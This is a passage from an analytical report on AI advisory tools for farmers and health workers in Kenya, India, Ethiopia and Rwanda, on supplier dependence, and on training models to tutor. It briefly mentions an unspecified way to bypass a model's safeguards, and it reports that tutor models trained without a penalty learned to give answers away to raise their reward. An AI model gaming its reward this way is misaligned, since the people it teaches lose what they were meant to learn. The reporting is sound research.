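The Uttar Pradesh trial compared all three routes between 2023 and 2025. Its report, *Phygital extension drives climate-resilient smallholder transitions* (2026), favours combining a digital service with an agent ("phygital" blends "physical" and "digital"). Farmers who used the service, directly or through someone else, adopted more soil and water conservation methods than farmers in the comparison villages. But if farmers chose whether to use it, keener farmers may have been more likely to do so, which could explain some of the difference.

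The service made little difference to practices that farmers already knew well, such as crop rotation and spreading manure, but much more to less familiar ones, such as planting belts of trees and building banks to catch rainwater. This is encouraging for building local skill, because a farmer who has learned to make a rainwater bank can make another without the app.

*The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that access to a digital service in Odisha improved farmers' knowledge and their use of recommended practices. The knowledge result is the closest these farming studies come to a positive skill effect. Rice yields rose modestly on average, and the benefits were concentrated in areas hit by certain kinds of bad weather, where harvests rose by up to 9% and severe crop losses fell by up to 21%. Satellite measurements of plant growth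 supported the main survey results.

Neither Indian trial shows what a language model adds. A chatbot can answer a question nobody prepared for, which should make it more useful than a fixed message, but it can also make up an answer.

The Kenyan trial should help show whether AI advice builds farmers' skills, because its main outcomes include their knowledge and ability to make decisions, as well as which practices they adopt. Abate and colleagues (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, divided 600 villages into four equal groups. Farmers in one group get the FarmerChat app, another group gets a short video of a local farmer meant to raise their ambitions, a third gets both, and the fourth gets neither. This design can show whether the app works better when farmers also see what someone like them has achieved.

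The Ethiopian trial in *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (Abate et al., 2026) trains agents in 106 villages to use FarmerChat. In another 106, it also encourages the trained agents to introduce the app to farmers. A third group of 105 villages gets neither the training nor the encouragement. Comparing the first two groups will show what farmers gain from having the app themselves when their agent already has it. No group gets the app without an agent, so the trial can't show whether direct advice would work alone.

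The study could also miss a worthwhile gain in income, because the researchers expect to detect a rise in farm revenue reliably only if it is at least 21%. The harvest gains in Odisha were less than half that size, even in the areas that benefited most.

Both registrations list their trials as ongoing and report no results. The Kenyan intervention runs until the end of 2026 and the Ethiopian one until the end of 2027.

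Until then, the best evidence on how to introduce FarmerChat comes from differences between users in the Kenyan survey. Women were more likely than men to have first heard of the app at a training session (42% against 15%) and to say that it met all their needs (51% against 37%). The training may have helped, but the women also differed from the men in age and education.

### When a farmer asks again

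A farmer can reuse some of the answers she gets. Once she knows how to keep weevils out of stored maize, she can do it every year and teach her children. Other information, such as next week's forecast, today's bean price or news that armyworm has reached the next village, is of little use a month later, and she couldn't work it out alone however skilled she was.

A farmer who returns every season for information that goes out of date is being sensible. American farmers consult crop advisers and use weather stations and soil surveys, as Pethe points out, and nobody takes this as a sign that they can't farm. It would be more worrying if a farmer asked every year how to store the same kind of maize.

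Many questions call for both kinds of information. When the bean farmer in Embu asks when to plant, the app could give her only a date, but then she would have to ask again next year. It could instead tell her to wait until rain has soaked the soil to a certain depth, and add that heavy rain is forecast for Thursday, so that next year she would need only the forecast.

Reusable knowledge can also become outdated. Collis and colleagues note that the weather no longer follows the patterns farmers have relied on for centuries. A farmer who checks an app instead of planting on her grandmother's date hasn't necessarily lost a skill, because that date may no longer work. Some facts that never change are still better looked up, such as pesticide doses, because checking every time is safer than trusting memory.

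Much of what FarmerChat's users ask about seems to be reusable. In the 2024 study, the most common topics were pests and diseases, soil management and storage. Among farmers in the 2025 survey who described what they had done with an answer, most had adopted a new practice or changed an old one. Only 23% had just gained information, such as a forecast or a market price.

There is also some evidence that people get better at using the app. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues had GPT-4 grade over 20,000 questions and found that the questions became clearer over time, mainly because of the most active users. But asking clearer questions is a different skill from farming. Digital Green has added follow-up questions that users can tap instead of writing their own, and at busy times these made up over 45% of interactions.

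Digital Green could use its logs to look for dependence. If farmers are learning, those who keep using the app should ask fewer basic questions about storage and spacing over the years, while still asking about weather and prices. The logs alone wouldn't prove that farmers had learned, since a farmer might stop asking about storage because the advice was useless. Researchers would also need to test farmers' skills directly, for example by asking them to identify diseased leaves without their phones.

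Relying on FarmerChat for forecasts is harmless only while it or a similar service exists. In the Kenyan survey, 87% of respondents said they couldn't easily find a good alternative. Most had never had a similar service, so if FarmerChat closed, they might be no worse off than before it arrived, though they would be worse off if the extension agents had gone in the meantime.

### More agents or fewer?

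Digital Green presents FarmerChat as a way to strengthen extension services. It spread first through extension agents, and by 2024 about 12,000 of them were using it to serve 500,000 farmers, according to the Rockefeller Foundation. In *Cultivating the Future* (2026), Digital Green promises to build the app into public extension. In *Asking the right questions*, Jones-Garcia, Davis and Singaraju likewise describe chatbots as a supplement to human agents.

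Agents in Kenya often get questions outside their own expertise, and used to spend a lot of time searching online or asking a supervisor. High and colleagues report that the app takes over some routine questions and leaves agents more time for difficult ones. Agents and lead farmers also introduce the app, explain its answers and persuade people to trust it. Older or less educated farmers are less likely to use it without their help.

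But the agents may learn less themselves, as Penda's clinicians in Nairobi may have when they consulted each other less. An agent who looks up an unfamiliar cattle disease in the app instead of phoning a supervisor may need the app for the next case too. The Ethiopian researchers could find out by giving agents in villages with and without FarmerChat a test to complete without the app.

Governments might also use chatbots as a reason to hire fewer extension officers. Several people in the Kenyan survey praised FarmerChat because they no longer had to contact an officer, and one called it cheaper. This helps them, since the officer often wasn't available. But a finance ministry short of money, perhaps after losing foreign aid, could take the same comments as a reason to leave vacancies unfilled. There is little evidence so far on whether this is happening.

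India's own service, Kisan Sarathi, suggests that human staff still matter a great deal. It connects farmers by phone and online with 4,767 government scientists. According to IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026), it has 29.5 million registered farmers, 98% of whom signed up in person at a local farm science centre. Only 21,517 joined through a mobile app. But the service has handled only 1.9 million questions in five years, or about one for every 15 registered farmers.

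Cutting extension staff would eventually make the chatbots worse too. FarmerChat's reviewers include people with extension experience, and its documents come from the same research institutes and ministries that agents work with. When a new pest arrives, someone has to see it in a field, identify it and find out which treatment works locally before the app can include advice on it. A government that cut its agents would save their salaries immediately, but the app's advice would slowly go out of date while its wording stayed just as confident.

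A ministry can watch for this by tracking how many agents it employs and how many farmers they visit, in districts with and without a chatbot. The Kenyan trial will provide some evidence, because one of its main outcomes is how much farmers use extension services once they have FarmerChat.

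## Rwanda: a national health service using foreign models

Companies, charities or research teams ran most of the assistants in the earlier trials. Rwanda's government plans to use AI in its public health service, so a supplier's decision could affect far more people. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, compared with about a hundred clinical officers at Penda.

These workers already follow national step-by-step rules for common illnesses. The government has put the rules into a smartphone app that uses no language model, and 1,500 workers had it by December 2024. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon et al., 2025) points out that the app may not handle unusual symptoms or conditions the rules leave out. A language model could answer questions about those, and two American AI companies have offered to help.

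### What Rwanda has agreed to

In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, which aims to reach 1,000 African primary care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028, beginning in Rwanda (OpenAI, *Horizon 1000*, 2026). According to GeekWire, the tools should help staff with patient intake, triage, follow-up and referrals, and the commitment is "up to" $50 million. That is at most $50,000 per clinic, and some of it will come as technology and advice instead of cash. In July 2026, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described the use of AI in these clinics as a plan.

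In February 2026 the government also signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic will help the health ministry with its plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and maternal deaths, but it hasn't announced a particular tool for clinics. It has made more specific promises to government programmers.

| Programme | Provider | What it provides | Term |
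|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon1000 | Gates Foundation and OpenAI | Up to $50 million in money, technology and support, for several countries | Target date of 2028 |
| Memorandum with Anthropic | Anthropic | Claude for government programmers, credits to pay for using it, training, help with health goals | Three years from February 2026 |
| Rwanda AI Scaling Hub | Gates Foundation | Up to $7.5 million to spread AI projects | Three years from April 2025 |

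All three dates fall between 2028 and early 2029, so Rwanda could lose most of this support within about a year. When the partners announced the two AI companies' programmes, they didn't explain who would pay afterwards or who would hold patients' data. The Ministry of ICT and Innovation's *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI* promises "strong country ownership" and sustainable use without giving a plan for 2029.

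Teachers may face this problem sooner. Under an earlier agreement with Anthropic and the training company ALX, up to 2,000 educators and some civil servants take a course in using AI. Those who finish the course get a year of access to Claude, according to the Ministry of Education's *ALX, Anthropic, and The Government of Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative*. After that, a teacher who has planned every lesson with Claude will need someone to pay for access to keep working that way.

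Rwanda is also building its own institutions. It opened a National Health Intelligence Centre in April 2025 to use health data as it comes in, and the cabinet approved a national AI agency in June 2026 (allAfrica, *Govt to Set Up National Artificial Intelligence Agency*, 2026). But the most useful tool Rwandans have built so far for judging foreign models is probably a collection of questions.

### Questions from 101 health workers

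Over three weeks, 101 community health workers in four districts recorded questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, about the kinds of patients they see. They used an app from Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan technology company. Local nurses discarded about a fifth of the recordings, which were inaudible or missing important details, leaving 5,609 questions.

Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, then collected answers from five models and from Rwandan general practitioners (GPs) and senior nurses. Six senior Rwandan doctors marked the answers to about 500 of the questions on 11 criteria, such as accuracy, possible harm and fit with local conditions. Here are the average marks out of 5 for the answers in English:

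| Who answered | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2 (Google) | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 4.53 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 4.16 |
| Meditron-70B (open-weight medical model) | 3.99 |
| Rwandan GPs | About 3.7 |

In Kinyarwanda, Meditron's answers were unusable. The other four models scored 0.15 points lower on average than in English, but still clearly higher than the clinicians. Kinyarwanda answers also cost about a quarter more, because these models split Kinyarwanda words into more pieces and their owners charge by the piece. All five models are now old, and newer ones may well have narrowed the gaps in both score and cost.

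Mwaniki and colleagues note that their Kenyan test produced a similar result. But the test in Rwanda was easier for the models than a clinic would be, because the health workers had just had a day's training in how to describe a case fully and the nurses had removed the worst questions. The clinicians also wrote short answers, and lost marks mainly for leaving things out. A health worker treating a sick child may prefer three correct sentences to a page. Length probably doesn't explain the whole difference in scores, though. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up using the same questions, found that human markers favoured longer answers only slightly.

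No health worker acted on any of the answers, so the study can't show whether patients would do better or health workers would learn. As in Kano, an answer can fit the description of a child perfectly and still be wrong for the child. Menon and colleagues planned an observational field study, which can test the advice under real conditions.

### What a country can do with its own questions

Rwanda can use the questions to test any model a company offers it. The health ministry can run the model on 500 of them, have doctors mark the answers, and compare the marks with those of the current model. At the study's rate of $9.17 per marked answer, with two doctors marking each, this would cost about $9,000. The ministry could repeat the test whenever a supplier changed the model. Such testing builds a modest capability, because it makes the ministry better at replacing the models it uses.

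The test works only if the models haven't seen the questions. Rutunda and colleagues published 524 of them, and future models may learn from those. They gave the full set to the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, which runs health programmes for the ministry and keeps the data on a secure system. Researchers who want access must offer a "fair value exchange" that benefits the people who supplied the information. Controlling access gives Rwanda some bargaining power and keeps most of the questions useful as a test.

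Others have started to build on this work. *KinyaMed* (2026), a project to create medical text in Kinyarwanda, calls these questions the most useful clinical resource it found in the language. One limitation for that purpose is that the questions record what health workers ask clinicians, not what patients tell health workers.

The set wasn't very expensive to make. Judging by the published fees, sorting the questions, correcting the text and writing the clinicians' answers cost about $30,000 to $45,000, not counting software, phones or the researchers' time. However, The Borgen Project reports that the Gates Foundation paid for the study, and several of the researchers work for the charity PATH in London. Rwanda holds the data, but it hasn't yet shown that it would pay for the next round.

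Local developers gained experience from the project but also lost some work to a foreign model. Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company, first used its own software to translate the questions from Kinyarwanda into English, and linguists had to correct about 79% of those 2,784 translations. The team then decided that GPT-4o was good enough and used it for the rest, and the linguists corrected only about 4% of those. The switch saved a lot of effort, but it left the company relying on an American model to translate from Kinyarwanda.

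### Checking costs more than answering

The model itself would be cheap enough for Rwanda to pay for without donors. If every community health worker asked one question each working day, the country would need about 15 million answers a year. At the study's prices, the costs would be roughly:

| | Per answer | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer in Kinyarwanda | $0.0044 | $66,000 |
| A check by Claude Opus 4.1 | $0.12 | $1.8 million |
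| A check by a doctor, at a tenth of the study's rate | $0.92 | $13.8 million |

Longer conversations and stronger models would cost more, and the table leaves out phones, data and support staff. Doctors wouldn't check every answer in practice, but having them check even 1% at their full rate would cost about $1.4 million a year, around 20 times the model's fee. If donors leave, a ministry short of money may therefore keep the assistant and stop checking its answers.

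AI can't yet take over the checking. Williams and colleagues compared five AI judges with the doctors' marks. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, but it matched the doctors on only 4 of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 was too harsh and Gemini 2.5 Pro too generous, and combining several models raised the number of matches only to five. Four of the five judges did worse in Kinyarwanda, though the evidence for Gemini was weak. None of the judges found demographic bias in about 3,000 answers, but the doctors thought some answers were biased.

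The judges had only simple instructions, and giving them Rwanda's clinical guidelines might help. Still, OpenAI had reported that one of its models matched doctors on every criterion in HealthBench, its own medical test. The results don't contradict each other, because the two tests mark answers differently. But a ministry shouldn't assume that a judge that works on the supplier's test will also work on the ministry's own test.

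### How a supplier can let a country down

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time (11:21 p.m. in Kigali) on Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government cited national security, and Anthropic understood the concern to be a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had to turn both models off for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

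The order didn't cover Anthropic's other models, so a health service using one of those would have been unaffected. But a clinic that depended on Fable 5 would have lost access to it for almost three weeks because of a dispute unrelated to its country, its patients or anything it had done.

Export rules are only one of the ways in which a supplier can harm its users:

- The price can rise. In October 2026 the US health department's $1 deal for Claude was about to expire, and Bruce (2026), in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*, reports that the department planned a new contract with Anthropic without inviting competitors. If a rich country's health department would rather not shop around once its staff are using a model, Rwanda's may not want to either.
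- The supplier can retire or replace a model, as Google did during the Sierra Leone trial. A health ministry would want to test the new version first.
- A model can keep its name and behave differently. When Fable 5 came back, it handed some routine tasks, including coding, to an older model, according to RANE (2026).
- The terms can change. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, so that it could investigate misuse. A hospital that had promised patients not to store their records abroad might have had to stop using the model.
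- A company can limit who gets a model. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI had also received a request to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. A limit by region would have the same effect on a country left off the list.
- The service can go down. The supplier's computers can fail, but so can the local internet or power supply, as teachers in Sierra Leone found, and a different supplier wouldn't have helped them.

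Most of these examples come from the United States, and none shows harm to a Rwandan patient, but they show that the risks are real and that some can materialize within hours.

### What the remedies cost

A country can reduce these risks in several ways, each of which leaves it relying on somebody.

| Remedy | Main cost | What the country still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Software that can switch models | Programmers, and a test of each new model | Another supplier willing and able to serve it |
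| Open-weight models | Engineers, and computers to run them | Foreign developers for better versions |
| Local hosting | Chips, cooling, backup power | Imported chips and steady electricity |
| Contracts | Lawyers and bargaining power | The supplier's government, whose orders come first |
| Local evaluation team | Time of doctors and linguists | Suppliers for the models, and often donors for the money |

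Switching models is the cheapest protection against a price rise or a withdrawn model. In the Rwandan test, a ministry that moved from GPT-4o to Gemini-2 would have lost nothing in quality. But both come from American companies, so a single US government order could cut off both. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, would have been a more independent backup. In English, it scored 0.37 points lower than GPT-4o but still higher than the GPs. It is less clear whether it would work in Kinyarwanda. Rutunda and colleagues include it in the Kinyarwanda scores but leave it out of their cost comparison because they say it couldn't work natively in the language.

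A supplier can't withdraw an open-weight model, but the country using it has to do more of the safety testing. AIthropology Lab's *What Delegation Leaves Behind* (2026) describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 31 of 857 model releases by nine Chinese developers. The developers may have run other tests, but a hospital can't rely on unpublished results.

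Local teams can also adapt open-weight models. In Nigeria, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, trained a version of Llama, from the American company Meta, on over 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health. They adjusted only a small number of added parameters, which keeps costs down. The trained model scored 4.9% better than the original. They warn that training on poor data can make a model worse, so clinicians' time to write and check the answers is the scarce resource.

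A country that runs an open-weight model on somebody else's computers still depends on their owner. Digital Umuganda ran Meditron itself, but on two Nvidia chips rented from Google. Moving such a model to a data centre in Kigali would protect it from a decision by Google and keep patients' data in the country. But the government would have to pay for enough chips to handle the busiest hour, and they would sit idle at night. Spread over an eight-hour day, 60,000 questions come to about two every second. The chips would still come from abroad, and the United States can restrict exports of chips as well as models.

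Few African countries are ready to host much AI. According to AIthropology Lab, the World Bank's *Africa Economic Update* of October 2026 reports that Africa has nearly 18% of the world's people but only 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and supplies around 2% of the data used to train AI. Most AI activity on the continent is in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The World Bank advises governments to focus on small, affordable applications suited to local needs rather than try to build the most advanced models.

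*KinyaEmbed* (2026) is a small Kinyarwanda model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, so that a computer can find passages with similar meanings. It could find the right page of a health guideline for a larger model to use in answering a question about a fever, but it can't give advice itself. Multilingual models from abroad are poor at finding Kinyarwanda passages because they were trained on so little of the language. A local component like this is useful with any supplier's model, so the health service could keep using it after changing suppliers.

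Contracts cost less than data centres, but they need to require notice before a model changes, limit price rises, specify where the data stays, and guarantee help with moving to a competitor. A memorandum of understanding usually records intentions and is hard to enforce. Even a binding contract wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running in June, because Anthropic had to obey the order. Rwanda's bill for 15 million answers is too small to give it much bargaining power with OpenAI, so small countries might get better terms by negotiating together.

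The other remedies work badly without a local evaluation team, although such a team can't itself keep a model running. A ministry that can't test models won't know which backup is good enough, whether local training helped, or whether the supplier has broken its promises about quality.

### Digital colonialism

Some critics think the harm starts long before a supplier withdraws anything. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that Western companies are using the promise of AI as the solution to social problems to gain the kind of power over African societies that colonial governments once took by force. She thinks the imported systems fit African problems badly, hold back local products and leave the continent dependent on Western software and infrastructure.

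Michael Kwet argues in *Digital Colonialism* (2019) that American companies have power over other countries because they own much of the software, hardware and networks those countries use. This ownership lets the companies profit from those countries and shape how people there live and work. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias compare collecting data to seizing land. In their account, companies treat records of people's lives as a raw material that is free to take.

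Rwanda's experience gives these critics a good case. When Digital Umuganda's translations needed heavy correction, switching to GPT-4o was sensible. A health ministry comparing the two would make the same choice, since better translation could protect patients. But each such choice takes customers, income and practice away from the local developer, whose product then improves more slowly and falls further behind. After ten years, there may be no local product left, even if every decision was reasonable and no company behaved badly. In a similar trap, a government that receives aid never gets enough practice at collecting taxes.

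Ordinary people also contribute more than they are paid for. The 101 health workers received phones and travel costs but no pay for their time, although their questions are now valuable. Rutunda and colleagues point out that AI hardware uses minerals such as tantalum from Rwanda, and that companies often employ low-paid workers in poorer countries to help train models.

Imported systems can also contain decisions that nobody in the country made. *Smarter Healthcare, Unequal Outcomes?* (Rennie Naidoo, allAfrica, 2026) describes an American healthcare algorithm that used past spending to estimate how ill people were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients with similar needs, so the algorithm ranked them as needing less care. A health ministry might never notice such a decision in a foreign model, especially if it evaluated the model with AI judges that couldn't detect bias.

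On this view, even the World Bank's sensible advice has a drawback. AIthropology Lab suggests that "small AI" could be a clever response to local conditions, or could leave African countries in a lesser role while others own the computing power. The outcome depends on who controls the data and the data centres.

Rwanda has kept some control over one valuable resource, the question dataset, and this partly answers the critics. A Rwandan institution holds the dataset, decides who can use it and can ask for something in return. The critics could reply that Rwanda has much less control over the models, which are worth far more.

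### What refusing would cost

Countries import many things they can't make, and doing so doesn't make them incompetent. A Rwandan doctor who prescribes an imported antibiotic still has to diagnose the patient. An accountant at the ministry can use American spreadsheet software for years and still know how to balance the books. Imports can also lead to local production. A factory in Rwanda's Rwamagana district now makes vaccination syringes, although a Chinese company owns it.

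The comparison is fair for an assistant that leaves the judgement to its user. It is weaker for one that makes the diagnosis, because the country is then importing the doctor's skill as well. Medicines are also easier to keep. If a manufacturer stops selling an antibiotic, the hospital still has its existing stock, unchanged, but an AI company can withdraw or alter a hosted model for every clinic at once.

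People who want to move quickly argue that waiting also harms people. In Rwanda in July 2026, Bill Gates warned that health inequalities would deepen if AI came to Africa only after rich countries had benefited (allAfrica, *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap*, 2026). Some medical AI already works at a large scale. Naidoo describes a South African programme that had used AI-assisted chest X-rays to screen more than 450,000 people for tuberculosis from 33 mobile clinics. A government that refused such software because it was foreign would probably miss people it could have treated.

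Nobody yet knows how many lives a country would lose by refusing language models. Rutunda and colleagues measured the quality of written answers, while the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues followed patients and found no clear reduction in treatment failures. The benefit could be larger in a Rwandan village, where the health worker has less training than a Kenyan clinical officer, or smaller if she can't tell which advice to follow. Gates's argument is a good reason to run trials quickly, but it isn't yet evidence that a country without a language model is losing a particular number of patients.

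Rwanda can use foreign models without making its whole health service depend on them, because it already has its own rules and an app that contains them. If the government keeps the rules up to date and has health workers use them without the language model on some days, the workers could return to a tool they know after losing a supplier. If it lets the app lapse because the model gives better answers, losing the supplier would leave them with only what they remembered.

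## How models can be trained to build users' skill

Rwanda can choose between suppliers, but almost any model it chooses will answer a health worker's question directly, even when she would learn more from a hint. Models do this because of how developers train them, and developers could train them differently.

### Why ordinary training favours answers

A developer first trains a language model to predict text. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) points out that much of this text pairs questions with answers. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and reward. People compare two replies to the same message, and the model gets a reward for producing the kind of reply they prefer.

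Suppose a pupil asks for 3/4 divided by 2/5. One reply works through the steps to get 15/8, and another asks her what it means to divide by a fraction. Most raters would probably choose the first because it is correct and complete. The second might leave her better at fractions next month, but the rater never finds out whether it did. Users who rate replies tend to have the same bias because they want to finish the task in front of them.

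### Putting a weight on later skill

A developer who also cared about skill could score each reply like this:

score = success now + λ × later unassisted success

Later unassisted success is the chance that the person handles a similar task without the assistant, and λ (lambda) sets how much weight it gets. In an invented example, a person given the answer succeeds 95% of the time now and 50% later, while a person given a hint succeeds 80% of the time now and 65% later.

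| λ | Score for the answer | Score for the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 2.75 |

The hint lowers success by 0.15 now and raises it by 0.15 later, so it scores higher only if λ, the weight on later success, is above 1. In general, λ has to exceed the success lost now divided by the success gained later.

In a maths lesson λ should be high, because the only purpose of an exercise is to make the pupil better at later ones.

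λ should be near zero when a child is in danger, even if the nurse expects to treat ten similar children on days when the network is down. Counting each of them as much as the child in front of her would make λ 10, which would strongly favor giving the hint. But the hint would lower this child's chances for the sake of patients who may never come, and neither the child nor the parents agreed to that. It is also unnecessary, because the nurse can study the case the day after she treats the child.

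### Telling the model to teach

The easiest way to change a model's behaviour is to give it instructions. Macina and colleagues tried this on TutorMoments, a test based on transcripts of real tutoring sessions. One AI model plays the student, and another scores the tutor from 0 to 1. They tested each tutor model once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that set out the marking scheme.

| Model | Avoids giving too much help: plain prompt | With marking scheme | Pushes the student to reason: plain prompt | With marking scheme |
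|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

Some improvement was to be expected because the model had seen the grading criteria, and no real students took part. But the gains are large enough to suggest that a strong general model can behave much more like a tutor without extra training.

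Somebody still has to write the instructions, and they can't cover every judgement a teacher makes. A pupil who opens an ordinary chatbot at home will be using it without them.

### Learning from teachers

A developer can also fine-tune a model on conversations between teachers and pupils, but this works only as well as the teaching in those conversations. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on messages from crowd workers acting as maths tutors, and its overall teaching score fell from 7.2 to 4.7 out of 10. Many of the tutors' messages were short and just asked the student to try again. GPT-4o did the scoring and may have undervalued a well-timed "try again", but a model trained to copy human tutors clearly picks up their weaknesses too.

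Google also had trouble with its data when it built LearnLM, a version of Gemini for teaching. According to *TeachLM* (2025), Google paid contractors to act as students, but the conversations were too noisy to train on. It relied instead on artificial conversations created with guidance from education experts.

In *LearnLM* (2024), Google's LearnLM Team trained a later version on conversations that each began with an instruction describing the teaching that followed, such as not revealing the answer. Raters then judged how well replies followed the instructions, and the team used these judgements for reinforcement learning. The team mixed this data with Gemini's ordinary training data so that the same model could tutor when told to and answer directly otherwise. The teacher or app developer who writes the instruction therefore in effect chooses λ.

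Education experts preferred LearnLM's tutoring to that of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Gemini model it was based on. But other experts played the learners, so the test measured professionals' opinions of the tutoring and not whether students learned from it.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a 2025 trial of LearnLM with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools, run on Eedi's online maths platform. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform offered either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats a human tutor worked alone, and in others LearnLM drafted each message for a human tutor to approve, edit or replace.

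| Help the pupil received | Corrected the same question | Got the first question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human tutor checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column is the better measure of skill, because pupils answered that question before getting any help with it. On that measure, LearnLM's lead over human tutors is 5.5 percentage points, with a range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 better, so the lead may not be real. The result also comes from an AI working with an experienced tutor who checked its messages, and most low-resource schools don't have a spare tutor to do that.

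The tutors approved 74% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged and found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. They most often stepped in because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had had enough. One tutor described pupils who already had the right answer and just wanted to move on. Three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said they had picked up new ways of teaching from the drafts, a gain in skill that a trial of pupils' scores would not measure.

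### Training on a simulated student

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of practice conversations, which is more than most researchers could arrange with real pupils. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used a second AI model as the student. Training worked like this:

1. The researchers picked a maths problem that the student model usually got wrong.
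2. The tutor model and the student model discussed it for up to 16 turns.
3. The student model tried the problem again several times, and the tutor's reward was the share of correct attempts.
4. Another AI model judged the conversation. If the tutor had given the solution away or taught badly, it lost some of its reward.
5. The researchers repeated this with eight conversations per problem and adjusted the tutor towards whatever had earned the most.

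The size of the penalty in step 4 made a big difference:

| Tutor | Rise in the student model's success (percentage points) | Conversations that gave the solution away |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o, told to act as a tutor | 33.1 | 35.2% |
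| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to tell the student the answer. This was the best strategy because the student model was tested on the same problem with the conversation still in its context. In the formula's terms, the reward mostly measured success now.

In the follow-up by Macina and colleagues, the student model was given a new problem of the same kind, with different numbers or a different story. It had access to its own side of the conversation but not the tutor's, so the tutor got no reward for a solution that only the tutor had written out. The tutor also received a fixed penalty for making a factual error or giving away the solution.

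The researchers then trained a small version of the tutor without those penalties. It gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for the version trained with the penalties, yet the student model improved by about the same amount. Because the student model was tested on a new problem, giving away answers no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either. People seem to differ from the student model, since the pupils in Turkey whose assistant gave answers did worse on the later test than those whose assistant gave hints.

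In TutorMoments, supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2% of the finished tutor's teaching moves, while asking students to justify their reasoning rose from 9% to 22%. But the tutor stopped asking students to work independently. It had learned to give hints but not to withdraw them, and scaffolding requires both. Each training conversation covered only one problem, so the tutor was never rewarded for letting the student try the next one alone.

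When all three models had plain prompts, its largest version scored 0.76 for avoiding too much help, higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. When they had the marking scheme, it scored 0.86, but the other two scored higher. A school that can afford a leading model might therefore do better to write good instructions for it. The trained tutors matter more for places that want to avoid depending on a supplier, because Macina and colleagues have released the models and the training materials. A university in Kigali could run one and train it further, although so far they have been trained only to teach maths.

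Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues used a quicker reward. They collected several possible tutor messages for each point in a conversation. One model predicted whether the student's next answer would be correct after each message, and GPT-4o graded the messages for good teaching. The researchers then trained a small model to favour the messages that did well on both measures. The predicted chance of a correct answer was 65% after the small model's messages, compared with 49% after GPT-4o's.

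A tutor can get a correct reply by asking an easier question. In one example, a student was struggling to work out the profit on 50 dozen strawberries, and the trained tutor asked her for 50 divided by 2. That may be the right next step for a confused student, but if every question is that easy, she will answer them all and still be unable to solve the whole problem by herself.

### Simulated students and real ones

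No real students took part in any of this reinforcement learning, and there is good evidence that simulated ones make different mistakes. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models played the students in real maths conversations from Eedi. Where the real student had made an error, GPT-4.1, using a prompt adapted from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, made the same one only 2% of the time. Models trained on real students' messages did better, but even the best made the same error only 8% of the time.

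Macina and colleagues simulate a student with a weak model that gets the problems wrong by itself, rather than asking a strong model to act confused. Its errors are genuine, but they are still a language model's errors. Unlike a human student, it doesn't get bored or embarrassed, and it can't forget what it learned over time. They also found that the simulated student's gains were a poor measure of tutor quality. Even tutors that nearly always gave the solution away produced about half the gain of good ones.

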